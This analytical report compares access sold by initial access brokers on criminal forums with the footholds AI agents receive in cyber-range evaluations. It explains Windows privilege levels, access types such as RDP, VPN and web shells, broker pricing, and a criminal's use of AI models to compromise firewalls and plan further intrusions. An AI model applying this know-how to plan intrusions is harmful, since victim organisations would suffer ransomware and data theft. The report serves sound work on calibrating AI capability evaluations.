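# Access sold by initial access brokers compared with the starting positions given to AI agents in cyber evaluations

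## Brokers who sell network access, and tests that hand it to AI agents

An initial access broker is a criminal who breaks into organisations' computer networks and sells the access to other criminals. The broker usually takes no part in what the buyers do next, which is often to encrypt the victim's files with ransomware and charge for unlocking them. People who test the hacking ability of AI models often skip the break-in too. They put an AI agent (a model that can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next) inside a simulated company network and measure how far it gets. The buyer and the agent don't necessarily start from the same position, and the difference affects what a test result means for real networks.

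### The trade in access

According to ZeroFox's *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026), brokers commonly get in through stolen passwords, phishing emails, remote desktop services that a company has left open to the internet, or flaws in devices at the network's edge. Once inside, they set up a way to return, then look for a buyer.

Many buyers belong to ransomware-as-a-service operations, in which a core group maintains the software and handles the extortion while affiliates carry out the attacks. ZeroFox estimates that the broker does work that usually takes weeks, and that an affiliate can then go from credentials to ransomware within hours. It names Akira, BlackBasta and Conti among the crews known for buying access. Other buyers include state-sponsored hackers and hacktivists, according to Cyberint's *Initial Access Brokers Report* (2025), which draws on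 two and a half years of posts from four criminal forums.

A broker's listing is normally a short forum post. Sellers tend to leave out the victim's name, because a company that learned of the break-in could block the access before the sale. According to Cyberint, they instead give the country, industry, revenue, access type and privilege level, and often the number of machines, the antivirus product and the data within reach. ZeroFox, however, finds that sellers often include company names, email domains or network addresses. One post that Cyberint reproduces offered access to a US corporation for $1,200. The buyer would get a remote desktop session with "domain user" rights through Citrix, a commercial product for opening a company's desktops and applications from elsewhere. Brokers with strong reputations sometimes post no details, only an invitation to get in touch. Other brokers work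 directly for a ransomware group and don't need to advertise.

The access type is the technical route in. RDP, Microsoft's remote desktop protocol, lets the buyer control a computer as though sitting in front of it, and RDWeb is the web portal through which staff open such desktops and applications. VPN access is a login that connects an outside computer to the internal network. A web shell is a script on a web server that runs commands there for anyone who can reach it. These routes give buyers quite different starting positions, even apart from privileges. A buyer with RDP access works on the victim's own machine, alongside whatever security software runs there. VPN access lets the buyer work from a computer of their choice with their own tools, but they may not yet control anything inside the network.

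Security software is a large part of what a buyer has to deal with. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches a machine for malicious activity and blocks it. ZeroFox notes that sellers may tell buyers what protection the victim runs. This is useful because the same login can be much harder to exploit on a machine that is being watched.

### Accounts and machines in a Windows domain

Privilege levels are hard to understand without knowing how most companies organise their Windows computers. A Windows domain is a set of machines and accounts under common management. A shared directory called Active Directory stores the accounts' names, passwords and other details, according to Microsoft's *Active Directory Domain Services Overview*. A server called a domain controller makes this directory available to the other machines and, according to Microsoft's *Network Domains and Domain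 Controllers*, handles login requests for the machines that trust it. When an employee types a password into an office laptop, the laptop can have a domain controller check it. One account therefore works on many machines, and an intruder who takes over a domain controller has power over all the accounts.

About seven in eight of the listings that Rapid7 counted for *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) offered one of three privilege levels.

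A *domain user* is an ordinary account that is valid across the whole domain. It typically gives access to resources that a company shares with its staff, such as file servers, printers and internal websites. A *local administrator* has full control of one machine and no special rights on any other. A *domain administrator* has control over the machines and accounts of the entire domain. This is because, according to Microsoft's guide to security groups, the Domain Admins group belongs by default to the Administrators group on every computer that joins the domain, including domain controllers.

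The lower two of these three levels, domain user and local administrator, are hard to rank. A domain user can log in across the network but may not control any machine on it, while a local administrator fully controls one machine but may have no access to the others. A local administrator's reach also depends on which machine it is. Microsoft points out that an administrator on a domain controller has unrestricted access to the domain.

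The term "domain user" is also imprecise. Windows puts every new domain account into the Domain Users group by default, and the built-in Administrator account is a member too. Membership therefore indicates only a minimum level of rights, and Cyberint warns that such an account could have any level the company has granted it. A buyer who sees "domain user" in a listing can expect an ordinary employee's login but can't be sure of getting one. Brokers and buyers do treat domain administrator access as a separate category. ZeroFox puts the average price of domain administrator credentials at about $8,167, compared with $500 to $5,000 for a domain user's.

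### Cyber ranges and assumed breach

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attack and defence. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page guide from the US standards agency, defines it as an interactive representation of an organisation's network, systems, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. The machines may be physical, virtual or a mixture. Researchers who test AI agents on a range usually give the agent an attack machine, a computer stocked with hacking tools. The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Agents in the original evaluation on it had the tools of Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for attack machines, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

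Many such tests follow a design called assumed breach, in which the attacker starts with a foothold, meaning any working position inside the target's systems from which an attack can continue. The design comes from the security firms that companies hire to attack them. Lang (2024), in *Assumed Breach*, an account from the testing firm TrustedSec, traces its appeal to improvements in defence. Once endpoint detection and response (EDR) software had spread, hired attackers needed more time to stay hidden, so at first they lengthened their engagements. Some clients would pay for several months of stealthy work, but others could not afford it, and starting inside the network kept the price down.

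Cost is only one reason to give testers access from the start. *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026), from the testing firm SpecterOps, argues that phishing or attacking a company from outside can use up much of an engagement and still leave the important questions unanswered. On this view, someone will get in eventually, and the client needs to learn whether its staff would notice and respond. Strobes, a security vendor, calls the design "faster, cheaper, repeatable". Repeatability matters even more in AI testing than in consulting, because comparing two models takes many runs of each from an identical start. If luck with a phishing email decided whether some runs got past the first stage, the scores would be a poor measure of performance in the later stages of the attack.

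But the design was built to test whether a company's defenders would catch an intruder, which is what SpecterOps uses it for. The AI tests mostly have a different purpose. AISI measures how far an intruder can get, and its early ranges had no defenders. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, acknowledged that the ranges had neither active defenders nor defensive tooling, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. It limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks "where access to a network has been gained". A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* similarly described the ranges as undefended networks to which the attacker already has initial access.

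Some tests start the agent outside the network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) gives the agent a list of addresses it can reach from outside, some of them decoys, and instructs it to find the exploitable one, take over that host and work inward. The test networks are also getting harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, even though it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route through it. Such results make it harder to attribute an agent's success to a weak target, so the starting position deserves a closer look.

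### What the comparison has to settle

A test that starts an AI agent inside the network leaves out breaking in, which is a hard part of the attack. That omission is fairly reasonable, because an attacker who cannot break in can pay a broker for access. But it is reasonable only to the extent that the tester gives the agent access that a buyer could actually get.

Suppose a criminal buys access to a network and runs a model from there. A tester runs the same model against the same network, with the same defences and budget. The only difference is the starting position, meaning everything the attacker has at the outset: network reach, working shells (command lines on particular machines), credentials, tools and information. The test's success rate overstates what the buyer could do if the tester gives the agent more than the buyer would get, and understates it if the tester gives less. The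 defences must be equal in this comparison because an undefended range also raises the success rate. That is a separate distortion, and a tester could correct one without correcting the other.

The size of the error depends on what the extra access lets the agent skip. If a model can almost always get from a domain user's login to domain administrator rights on a given network, starting it with administrator rights would change its score very little. The same access could account for most of the success of a model that usually fails at that stage.

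Often, too, each position has advantages the other lacks. For example, an agent might start on a fully equipped attack machine that can reach the internal network but have no account there, while a buyer might have an employee's login on a desktop monitored by EDR. The agent has better tools and more freedom to use them, but the buyer has credentials. Which position is better depends on the network, so someone would have to run the attack from both to find out.

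Words like "foothold" and "inside" don't help with any of this because they fit nearly every case. TrustedSec alone offers seven kinds of engagement called "assumed breach", which Lang lists as follows.

| Scenario | What the tester starts with | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on compromise | A valid login to the company's cloud accounts | 1 week |
| Network pivot | Control of an employee's computer, or a laptop or virtual desktop with domain credentials; the client approves the attack tools in advance | 2 weeks |
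| Endpoint compromise and pivot | Control of a working employee's computer, with tools that must evade its defences | 3 weeks |
| Perimeter compromise | Code running on a web or database server, with the application's own rights | 3 weeks |
| DevOps | A developer's laptop and account | 3 weeks |
| Workstation compromise | A standard laptop or virtual desktop with a non-administrator login | 2 weeks |
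| Physical breach | A hidden device with a lasting connection to the internal network | 2 weeks |

The testers in the first and last rows both have a foothold. The first can read whatever the cloud account opens but does not examine the internal network. The last is on the internal network from the start, and the listed requirements do not include an account. The second and third rows can begin at the same employee's desk, but the minimum engagement is a week longer when the tools have to get past the endpoint defences. Lang also refuses a spare laptop with a generic login for the third scenario, on the grounds that attackers rely heavily on the traces of a person's daily work to find their way around. This is a problem for simulated networks, which contain no such traces unless the designers create them.

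A fair comparison therefore has to begin with a way of describing footholds that fits both a forum post and a test's documentation. The next steps are to measure what brokers advertise, check that measure, since sellers have reasons to exaggerate and the best access may never appear in public, and establish what access each test gives its agent. The two can then be compared. The result, together with evidence on how much the starting position affects scores, can help a tester choose where the next agent should begin.

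## Describing a foothold: seven things to record

*Initial Access Brokers (IABs)*, an entry in the security company Kaspersky's encyclopedia, describes access for sale by two parameters, the connection method and the privilege level, which it says together determine what the buyer can do. But these parameters don't specify whether the buyer's own hacking tools will run, or whether the login also needs a code from an employee's phone. They also fit tests poorly. If a tester connects an attack machine to the internal network, the agent has no connection method in the broker's sense and may have no account.

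An access profile describes a foothold in seven parts, which apply to a listing and a test alike:

1. Network reach: which machines and services the attacker can connect to.
2. Code execution: whether the attacker can run programs, on which machine, and with what rights there.
3. Credentials: which accounts the attacker can log in with, and what those accounts may do on each machine and across the domain.
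4. Tools: what software the attacker has at the start.
5. Defences: what stands in the way, such as EDR, an internal firewall or multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password.
6. Knowledge: what the attacker already knows about the network, from a rough count of machines to a full map.
7. Duration and sharing: how long the access will last, and whether anyone else has it.

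Reach and credentials are separate properties of a foothold. An attacker may be able to send traffic to a file server without having an account that the server accepts, or may have a valid account but no route to the server.

The profile describes the foothold at the moment of handover. Passwords stored on the machine belong under credentials only if the seller or tester supplies them. The attacker still has to find any others, so listing those would count results of the attack as part of the starting position.

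"None" and "unstated" also need separate entries. A test designer who built a network without EDR can write "none". When a seller doesn't mention EDR, the entry should be "unstated", because the victim may well have it.

### What each access type confers

The access types differ most in where the attacker's programs run. With VPN access, they run only on the attacker's own computer, which has the attacker's tools and which the victim doesn't monitor. NIST's guide to telework and remote access explains that these programs communicate with servers inside the organisation through an encrypted tunnel. The machines they contact may still have EDR.

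VPN logins vary in how much of the network they reach. The company's VPN gateway may give a user access to much of the network, or only to one subnet (a section of the network) or to particular applications on certain servers. NIST suggests that organisations consider checking a device's security before letting it use the internal network, and an attacker's computer might fail such a check. According to Rapid7's *Compromise for Sale* (2025), brokers often sell working VPN credentials for accounts that don't require a second factor. In many of the cases that Rapid7 observed in late 2025, the access offered came with domain user privileges. The buyer may learn which addresses the connection can reach, but little else about the network.

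RDP access is nearly the reverse. The buyer's programs run on one of the victim's machines, which may be a workstation or a server, and what the buyer can reach depends on where that machine sits in the network. NIST notes that remote desktop access to an employee's office computer opens all the applications, data and other resources that the employee normally has there. The buyer can also learn a good deal from the machine, including from the traces of daily work that Lang considers so useful to attackers. The tools are whatever the machine already has, and anything the buyer adds must get past its security software. That software matters more because encryption hides the session's contents from firewalls and intrusion detection at the network's edge. The credential can be anything from an ordinary user's login to a domain administrator's.

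RDWeb access may give a buyer much less than a desktop. According to Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Services roles*, a company can publish whole desktops or single applications through the portal, and can limit each to chosen users. One buyer might get a complete Windows desktop and another only the program for entering timesheets. Either way, the software runs on a company server. Several people usually share that server, and when they do, they must sign in with non-administrative accounts. The buyer therefore starts without control of the machine, under whatever security software the company runs there. They can use only the published programs and know only what those programs display.

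Citrix access usually works in much the same way. NIST classes such products as portals, and points out that a portal limits which applications users can run, and therefore which servers they can reach. In one variant, virtual desktop infrastructure, the user works on a virtual machine that the system discards at the end of the session. A buyer's login could then stay valid for months, but everything they saved on the desktop would disappear each time they signed out. If a listing gives only "Citrix" as the access type, the buyer can't tell which of these arrangements to expect.

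For all four of these types, the buyer often gets just a username and password. Recorded Future (2022) lists credential pairs for corporate VPNs, RDP services and Citrix gateways among the most common for sale on leading criminal forums. A password stops working when the company changes it, and the seller can keep a copy or sell it again. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers* (2025) raises the possibility that a broker has sold access to one network to several attackers, which is hard for a buyer to check.

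Some logins do last. Kroll's *Initial Access Brokers* reports that the consultancy's investigators often find one suspicious VPN or RDP login several days, weeks or even months before the ransomware. They think this login is probably the broker testing the password. But these cases come from attacks that succeeded, so they would rarely include access that a company cut off after two days, and typical access may be shorter-lived.

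F5's *Web Shells* explains that an attacker with a web shell can do only what the server's installed commands and the permissions of the web server process allow. F5, which sells network security products, examined the 14 web shells that come with Kali Linux and found that their functions included transferring files and querying databases. The buyer can therefore bring in some tools, if the server's security software doesn't block them, and may learn a lot about the website but little about the company's offices. The buyer may also struggle to reach the rest of the company, because organisations usually put internet-facing servers on a separate network from the one staff use, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security considerations for edge devices* (2025).

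Credentials are less clear for web shells. The buyer gets no employee's login, but the web server process runs under some account, and on Windows other servers may recognise that account. Microsoft's *Local accounts* describes two built-in accounts for services, one that presents the computer's own credentials to other servers and one that presents anonymous credentials. A seller who offers a "shell" seldom has room to specify which account it runs under. On duration, *NSA, ASD Release Guidance for Mitigating Web Shell Malware* (2020), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that web shells can give attackers persistent access to a network. Changing employees' passwords doesn't remove the shell. A web shell may also be the hardest kind of access to keep exclusive, since other people may find and use it.

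Firewall or VPN-appliance access means control of the device at the network's edge, whereas a VPN login only passes through it. The device connects to both the internet and the company's network, though a second firewall may still separate it from the systems that staff use. The attacker can change settings and sometimes run commands on the device itself. According to Trend Micro, its stripped-down operating system cannot run standard security agents, so it has no EDR. The operating system probably also limits which of the attacker's own tools will run. Other systems often trust the traffic the device sends.

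This access type stands out for the knowledge it gives the attacker. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used commercial AI models to help compromise more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in early 2026. The configuration files on such devices contain VPN users' passwords in recoverable form, administrative credentials, the network's layout and its firewall rules. In one case the criminal gave an AI model a victim's complete internal network layout and confirmed credentials, and asked for a plan to compromise more systems. An agent that starts with this information has a very different task from one that must discover the network for itself.

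Passwords in a configuration file are a borderline case of credentials, because the buyer can read them almost at once but still has to find out which ones work and where. They can be very powerful. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes a case in which state-backed attackers compromised a domain administrator's account that the victim had improperly stored on a firewall. The access can also be durable, as in another case where restarting a Cisco device did not remove the attackers' backdoor.

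### Privilege is not a single ladder

A domain administrator account outranks both a local administrator and a domain user account, because it permits everything that either of them permits and more. Neither of those two outranks the other in this sense, although the usual names make local administrator sound like the higher rank.

In a company with 500 computers, a local administrator on one of them can read any file there, change any setting and create new accounts. According to Microsoft's guide to local accounts, these rights apply only to that device, so the account doesn't work on the other 499. A domain user can log in to shared services across the company and, according to Microsoft's *Appendix B*, a reference guide to privileged accounts, can by default read much of the company's directory but change little of it. This user may be unable to install a program on any of the 500 machines.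 Neither account ranks above the other, so privileges form what mathematicians call a partial order, in which only some pairs can be ranked.

Two local administrators on different machines also can't be ranked, since each controls a machine that the other doesn't. A seller who lists "local admin" may not specify whether the account exists on only one machine or is a domain account that the company has made an administrator of one machine. The domain account does outrank an ordinary domain user, because it has the same rights plus control of a computer.

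The access type can change how useful a privilege is. Under the default Windows settings that Microsoft describes, a local administrator account that signs in to a machine over the network, without opening a desktop, gets only a standard user's rights and cannot administer the machine remotely. An RDP session opens a desktop, so the restriction doesn't apply in the same way. The same local administrator's password may therefore be more useful with RDP access than with VPN access.

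Microsoft recommends treating domain administrators and members of the Enterprise Admins group as equivalent, because a member of either group can alter the directory to join the other, in some cases trivially. Their default rights differ, and neither group outranks the other on paper. Enterprise Admins can make changes across a whole forest, a structure that large organisations can use to join several domains. By default, however, they have no rights on workstations or ordinary servers, while domain administrators do.

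That recommendation ranks accounts by what their holders could obtain, whereas an access profile records what they have at the start. For most footholds the two must be kept separate, because the test measures whether an agent can get from one to the other. The main question is often whether an agent can turn a domain user's login into control of the domain, so the profile should not count that control in advance. Merging the groups does little harm for the most privileged accounts, where the remaining step may be trivial.

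For the same reason, a scale that scores domain user as one, local administrator as two and domain administrator as three would be misleading. Replacing a domain user's login with local administrator rights on a workstation does not clearly make the starting position easier. The agent gains control of one machine but may lose its ability to log in to any other, which would help on some networks and make the task harder on others.

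### A $1,200 listing, item by item

The post that Cyberint reproduced, offering access to a US corporation for $1,200, shows how much of a profile a seller typically fills in. The seller listed the price, the victim's country, industry, revenue and number of hosts, the domain user privilege, and the RDP session through Citrix. Cyberint treats the number of hosts as a rough guide to how many employees and machines the company has. The post is older than the April 2025 report that includes it, since an earlier edition with figures into 2024, *A Deep-Dive Into Initial Access Brokers*, describes it in the same words.

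For contrast, the right-hand column of the table describes a common test setup in general terms. The agent starts on an attack machine full of hacking tools, which is attached to the internal network but has no account on it. "Unstated" means that Cyberint's description of the post doesn't mention the item.

| Item | Buyer of the $1,200 listing | Attack machine without an account |
|---|---|---|
| Network reach | Unstated; depends on where the session runs and what it can reach | The internal network, or the part of it that the tester connects |
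| Code execution | A remote desktop session on a company system, presumably with an ordinary user's rights; any restrictions unstated | Full control of the attack machine, none of the company's machines |
| Credentials | One domain user account; any extra rights unstated | None |
| Tools | Unstated; at least the programs available in the session | A full set of hacking tools |
| Defences | Unstated, including antivirus, EDR and multi-factor login | None on the attack machine; elsewhere, whatever the tester installs |
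| Knowledge | Industry, revenue and number of hosts; no map of the network | Whatever the tester's instructions contain |
| Duration and sharing | Unstated | The length of the run, with no one else present |

The seller leaves four of the seven items blank and only partly fills in the other three. The buyer gets a remote desktop session but reaches it through Citrix, so even the access type is mixed, and a portal's restrictions may apply.

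Two different purchases would fit this description. A good one gives the buyer a full desktop with basic antivirus, no second login step and no rival buyers. In a bad one, the desktop resets after every session, EDR monitors it, and the company changes the password within a week. An evaluator who wants to reproduce the listing has to choose between such versions and should record the choice as an assumption.

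Almost 40% of the listings that Cyberint collected did not name an antivirus product. Cyberint cautions that even when a seller names one, there may be other protection that the broker overlooked or could not detect. A completed entry for defences is therefore better read as a minimum.

The buyer of the $1,200 listing can immediately log in to the domain and read general information about its accounts. Under the default settings in Microsoft's guide, reading this information requires an account that a domain controller has authenticated. The agent on the attack machine has no such account, so it must first find a credential or a weakness. However, the agent has better tools, since the buyer may be limited to a few office programs.

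The hidden device in TrustedSec's physical breach scenario is a closer match to this attack machine than a VPN login sold by a broker, because it too can sit on the internal network without an account. The buyer of a VPN login also works from their own computer, but they have at least the login, which often belongs to a domain user.

Suppose the tester now adds a domain user's login to the attack machine. If the two accounts have similar rights, the agent's credentials are as good as the Citrix buyer's, and it still has its tools and its unmonitored machine. The buyer's remaining advantage would be a session already running inside the company, along with any files and evidence of working habits that the account's usual user has left there.

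## What brokers advertise: access types and privilege levels

The $1,200 listing was for a domain user's account and a remote desktop session. Several security firms read the criminal forums and count how often offers like this appear. Their percentages are hard to compare because the firms calculate them from different totals, cover different forums and may classify the same post differently. Journalists have also misreported one of the best-known figures.

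### Five forums in late 2025

The most detailed recent count is from Rapid7, which examined five forums in the second half of 2025: DarkForums, RAMP, Exploit, BreachForums and XSS. It found 530 threads offering 29 types of access. RDP was the most common type with 91 offers, followed by VPN with 55 and RDWeb with 48. Domain user was the most common privilege level with 144 offers, followed by domain administrator with 108 and local administrator with 42.

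Rapid7 also gives percentages, such as 21.2% for RDP and 32.1% for domain administrator, without stating the totals behind them, but these can be calculated from the counts. The 91 RDP offers give a total of about 429 access-type labels (91 ÷ 0.212), where a label is one appearance of a type or level in the count. The VPN and RDWeb figures give nearly the same total. For privileges, the domain administrator count of 108 gives a total of about 336 labels (108 ÷ 0.321), which fits all three levels.

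Both totals are well below the number of threads, 530, so a share of labels can be much larger than the corresponding share of threads. Every thread that advertises a domain administrator's account adds at least one such label, so at most 108 of the 530 threads (about 20%) can have advertised one.

| Label | Count | Share of labels of its kind | Largest possible share of the 530 threads |
|---|---|---|---|
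| RDP | 91 | 21.2% | 17% |
| VPN | 55 | 12.8% | 10% |
| RDWeb | 48 | 11.2% | 9% |
| Domain user | 144 | 42.9% | 27% |
| Domain administrator | 108 | 32.1% | 20% |
| Local administrator | 42 | 12.5% | 8% |

The last column gives maximums because one thread can offer several networks, or several ways into the same one. For the same reason, 194 (37%) is the minimum number of threads with no privilege label. Some of those sellers may have had a domain administrator's account and not mentioned it, so the 20% maximum applies only to what sellers advertised.

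Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* uses the same data but gives RDP's share of forum listings as 21.2%, when the correct figure is 17% (91 of 530). It also puts domain user and domain administrator together at roughly 75% of the privileges on offer. That is their share of privilege labels, but they appear in at most 48% of threads.

DarkForums had 221 threads and RAMP had 208, which add up to 429, the apparent number of access-type labels. The match may be chance, and Rapid7 presents the label counts as covering all five forums. If they came from only those two, domain administrator access would appear in at most 108 of 429 threads, or 25%.

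The data contain no offers at the local user level, meaning an ordinary account that works on only one machine. Rapid7 had recorded some a year earlier, and suggests that such accounts have lost their resale value because buyers want access that lets them move through the network. Sellers may also leave out a privilege level that would put buyers off, so local user accounts may have been for sale without being advertised as such.

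Rapid7 reports that RDWeb and VPN access often came with domain user rights, while RDP access came with either domain user or domain administrator rights. A realistic copy of a foothold therefore needs a privilege level that fits the access type. A domain administrator's account reached through RDP matches a common kind of offer, but the same account reached through RDWeb would be less typical. Rapid7 does not publish a count for each combination, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 91 RDP offers came with administrator rights.

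### Each forum sells something different

The combined figures also hide large differences between the forums.

| Forum | Threads | Leading access types | Privileges reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkForums | 221 | Fortinet, then SSH, RDP and root | No breakdown |
| RAMP | 208 | RDP, then VPN and Citrix | Domain user 56.4%, domain administrator 33.9% |
| Exploit | 53 | RDWeb | No breakdown |
| BreachForums | 30 | Remote code execution and shells | Domain user, domain administrator and local administrator, without shares |
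| XSS | 18 | Too few threads to analyse | Too few threads to analyse |

Fortinet makes the FortiGate firewalls that AWS described. SSH is a protocol for logging in to a machine's command line, mostly on Linux systems and network equipment, and root is the account with full control of such a machine. None of these corresponds exactly to one of the three Windows privilege levels. Root access to a Linux server, for example, is neither "domain user" nor "domain administrator" access, which is probably one reason so many threads have no privilege label.

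RAMP, an invitation-only forum where ransomware affiliates met brokers, was closer to the usual picture of an access broker's market. Rapid7 says its listings emphasised full domain access, but even there, offers of ordinary domain user accounts outnumbered offers of domain administrator accounts by about five to three.

On Exploit, sellers had moved from RDP to RDWeb since the previous year. Rapid7 attributes this to companies getting better at protecting RDP services exposed to the internet while leaving the web portals less well defended. Sellers on BreachForums mostly offered shells and remote code execution, which let a buyer run commands on a victim's server from outside. The samples are small, and a few busy sellers post much of what is on the two largest forums, so one seller's listings can determine which access type is most common. Most of the Fortinet offers on DarkForums came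 from a single account.

The typical listing therefore differs by forum. The most common offer on RAMP was an employee-level account on a Windows domain, reached by remote desktop, while on DarkForums it was access to a firewall.

### How "a level of privilege" became "admin access"

A year earlier, Rapid7 had analysed posts from July to December 2024 on three of these forums, Exploit, XSS and BreachForums. In its announcement, Rapid7 (2025) reported that 71.4% of sales came with "a level of privilege" in addition to a way in, and this became the most widely repeated figure. An ordinary domain user's account counts as a level of privilege here, and the firm's summary, *Compromise for Sale*, uses the term "user privileges".

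The announcement's headline, "71% Offering Privileged Access", was less careful, because "privileged access" usually means administrator rights in the security industry. Hipolito (2025) went further the same day, reporting in *Most cyber attack brokers sell admin access from USD $500* that 71% of listings included "administrator-level credentials". The 71% figure covered sellers naming any privilege, including the most ordinary one.

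The other figures from the same research suggest a lower share for administrator access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports that VPN accounts appeared in 23.5% of sales, domain user accounts in 19.9%, RDP in 16.7% and domain administrator accounts in 5.5%. Another 17.5% of sellers offered a single form of access with no privilege. Together with the 71.4%, this leaves about 11% of sales unexplained. Local administrators aren't listed separately, so the total for all administrators is unknown, but nothing in the research supports 71%.

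It is also unclear what these percentages are shares of, because the list mixes access types and privileges. Rapid7 adds the first three to conclude that almost 60% of listings involved one of them. That total is right only if no listing is counted twice, but a VPN login with domain user rights should count under both headings. The percentages may instead be shares of all labels. In that case, since 71.4% of sales carried a privilege label as well as an access-type label, there would be at least 1.7 labels per sale, and domain administrator accounts would appear in about 10% of sales instead of 5.5%.

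A ratio between two levels avoids this uncertainty because both are measured against the same total. Rapid7's figures show 3.6 domain user accounts for every domain administrator account in late 2024, and 1.3 in late 2025. Rapid7 interprets the change as a market shift from volume towards high-privilege access.

Part of that change must come from the choice of forums, because the second analysis added RAMP and DarkForums. RAMP's ratio was 1.7, so adding it would have lowered the average from 3.6 even if sellers elsewhere had changed nothing. But RAMP can't explain the whole drop, because the overall ratio of 1.3 is lower than RAMP's, so the other four forums together must have been below 1.3. DarkForums could account for this, or sellers on the older forums may have offered more administrator accounts. BreachForums, however, moved in the opposite direction. Rapid7 recorded only domain administrator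 access there in the 2024 data, but a year later it also recorded domain users and local administrators.

### A different count of 2024

The summary of Cyberint's report puts RDP at 55% and VPN at 33% for 2024, both far above anything in Rapid7's data. The chart behind those percentages shows only the top three access types, with 316 offers of RDP, 192 of VPN and 66 of shells. RDP's 55% is 316 of these 574 offers. The percentages leave out the email, database and file-share access that Cyberint also describes.

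The report doesn't give the total number of listings for 2024, but the country figures allow an estimate. If the 428 listings for the United States were 31% of the total, there were about 1,380 listings, which fits the charted counts for other leading countries. That would mean RDP appeared in about 23% of listings, VPN in 14% and shells in 5%. The first two are close to the 21.2% and 12.8% that Rapid7 found a year later, though Rapid7's figures are shares of labels, not listings. Most of the apparent disagreement about access types comes from leaving out the types ranked below third.

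Sources disagree about which type leads. Cyberint has RDP well ahead of VPN for 2024, while Rapid7 has VPN ahead in the second half of that year. KELA's *Access Brokers* (2025) also puts VPN ahead, 45% to 41%, but KELA, another firm that monitors these forums, gives neither a sample size nor a source. Its comparison figures for 2023, over 60% for RDP and 33% for VPN, look like Cyberint's numbers for two different years. Cyberint's chart for 2023 has VPN at only 20% of the top three. KELA's percentages are best left out of any calculation. The better-documented counts indicate that remote desktop and VPN logins are the two leading types, in an order that varies with the forum and the period.

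The privilege figures are harder to reconcile, partly because Cyberint's report is inconsistent. Its chart appears to show 98 offers of domain administrator accounts in 2024, 92 of local administrator and 76 of domain user, but the text lists domain user as the most common privilege, "with 98 instances".

Another sentence in the report helps to settle this. Cyberint puts the two administrator levels together at around 70% of the total. With the numbers as charted, they make up 190 of 266, or 71%. If the 98 belonged to domain user instead, the administrators' share would be 63%. The chart is therefore more likely to be right, and the text probably attached the highest number to the wrong level. (The resemblance to Rapid7's 71.4% is a coincidence, and the two figures measure different things.)

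The chart is also open to doubt. Cyberint says the three levels became more equal in the second half of 2023, but the bars for that year appear to be 68, 57 and 17. Both can be right only if nearly all the domain user accounts came late in the year. Anyone citing these numbers should give both readings, or at least name the chart as the source.

### Why two firms disagree about the same year

If the chart is correct, Cyberint found fewer domain users than domain administrators in 2024, while Rapid7 found 3.6 times as many domain users as administrators. Cyberint's sample covered the whole year and included RAMP, while Rapid7's covered six months and excluded it. RAMP is unlikely to explain the difference if its sellers behaved in 2024 as they did in 2025, when most of the privileges they advertised were domain user. Including it should then have given Cyberint more domain users.

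Cyberint and Rapid7 agree fairly well on how often sellers advertise domain administrator accounts, but they differ on domain users. Domain administrator accounts appeared in about 7% of Cyberint's sample, based on the estimate of 1,380 listings. Rapid7's figure is between 5.5% and roughly 10%, depending on what the percentages measure. For domain users, Cyberint's figure is under 6%, and Rapid7's is at least 20%.

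Rapid7 found some privilege in 71.4% of sales, whereas the three privileges in Cyberint's chart appear in at most 19% of its estimated listings. The most likely explanation is that the firms classify ordinary accounts differently. Rapid7 describes its "domain user" category as regular usernames and passwords, so its analysts may have put ordinary company logins there even when the seller did not use the term. Cyberint may have counted only privileges that the seller stated. This is a guess, because neither firm publishes how it classifies listings.

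If this is right, counting only stated privileges would make administrators look more common than they are. A seller who holds a domain administrator's account has a strong reason to advertise it, because it raises the price, while a seller with an employee's login has less reason to mention the level. A listing that names no privilege would therefore more often offer an ordinary account than a powerful one. The same reasoning applies to the 37% or more of threads without a privilege label in the late 2025 data.

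Estimates for domain administrator access are more stable than the headlines suggest. It made up an estimated 5% to 10% of public listings in 2024 and at most 20% in late 2025 (or 25% if the counts cover two forums). The share for local administrator access is less certain, at 35% of the top three privileges in Cyberint's 2024 chart but 12.5% of all privilege labels in Rapid7's data for late 2025.

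### Prices by privilege

Few firms publish prices for each privilege level. ZeroFox gives the fullest list, in which some entries are ranges and others are averages.

| Access | Asking price |
|---|---|
| Company VPN or Citrix login, low privilege | $100–2,000 |
| Company VPN login, verified | About $2,871 on average |
| Domain user | $500–5,000 |
| Local administrator | $1,000–10,000 |
| Domain administrator | About $8,167 on average |
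| Large enterprise or critical sector | $50,000–100,000 or more |

ZeroFox credits the VPN average to unnamed researchers and does not give the number of listings behind the other figures. The range for local administrator is exactly twice the range for domain user at both ends, which suggests that both ranges are rounded estimates rather than measurements.

Buyers seem to pay more for a local administrator's account than for a domain user's, though each account permits things the other doesn't. That could mean buyers generally find control of one machine more useful than an ordinary login that works across the domain. But price also depends on the victim. ZeroFox considers the company's annual revenue the main factor, because it limits the ransom a buyer can demand. It says country, sector and the likelihood of discovery also affect the price. A domain user's account at a large bank can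 cost more than full control of a small manufacturer's domain.

Price is also a poor guide to defences. Cyberint found that some listings with only Windows Defender, the antivirus built into Windows, cost more than others with three security products. Defender was also the most common product in Cyberint's 2024 listings, at 53%. SentinelOne and CrowdStrike, two makers of EDR software, accounted for 9% and 3%. The last two figures are best read as minimums.

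### The $113,275 average

Rapid7 reports an average asking price of $113,275 for late 2025, up from $2,726 a year earlier. In the title of its analysis, the firm describes a shift to "High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing", but the average on RAMP, the second-largest of the five forums, was about $6,400.

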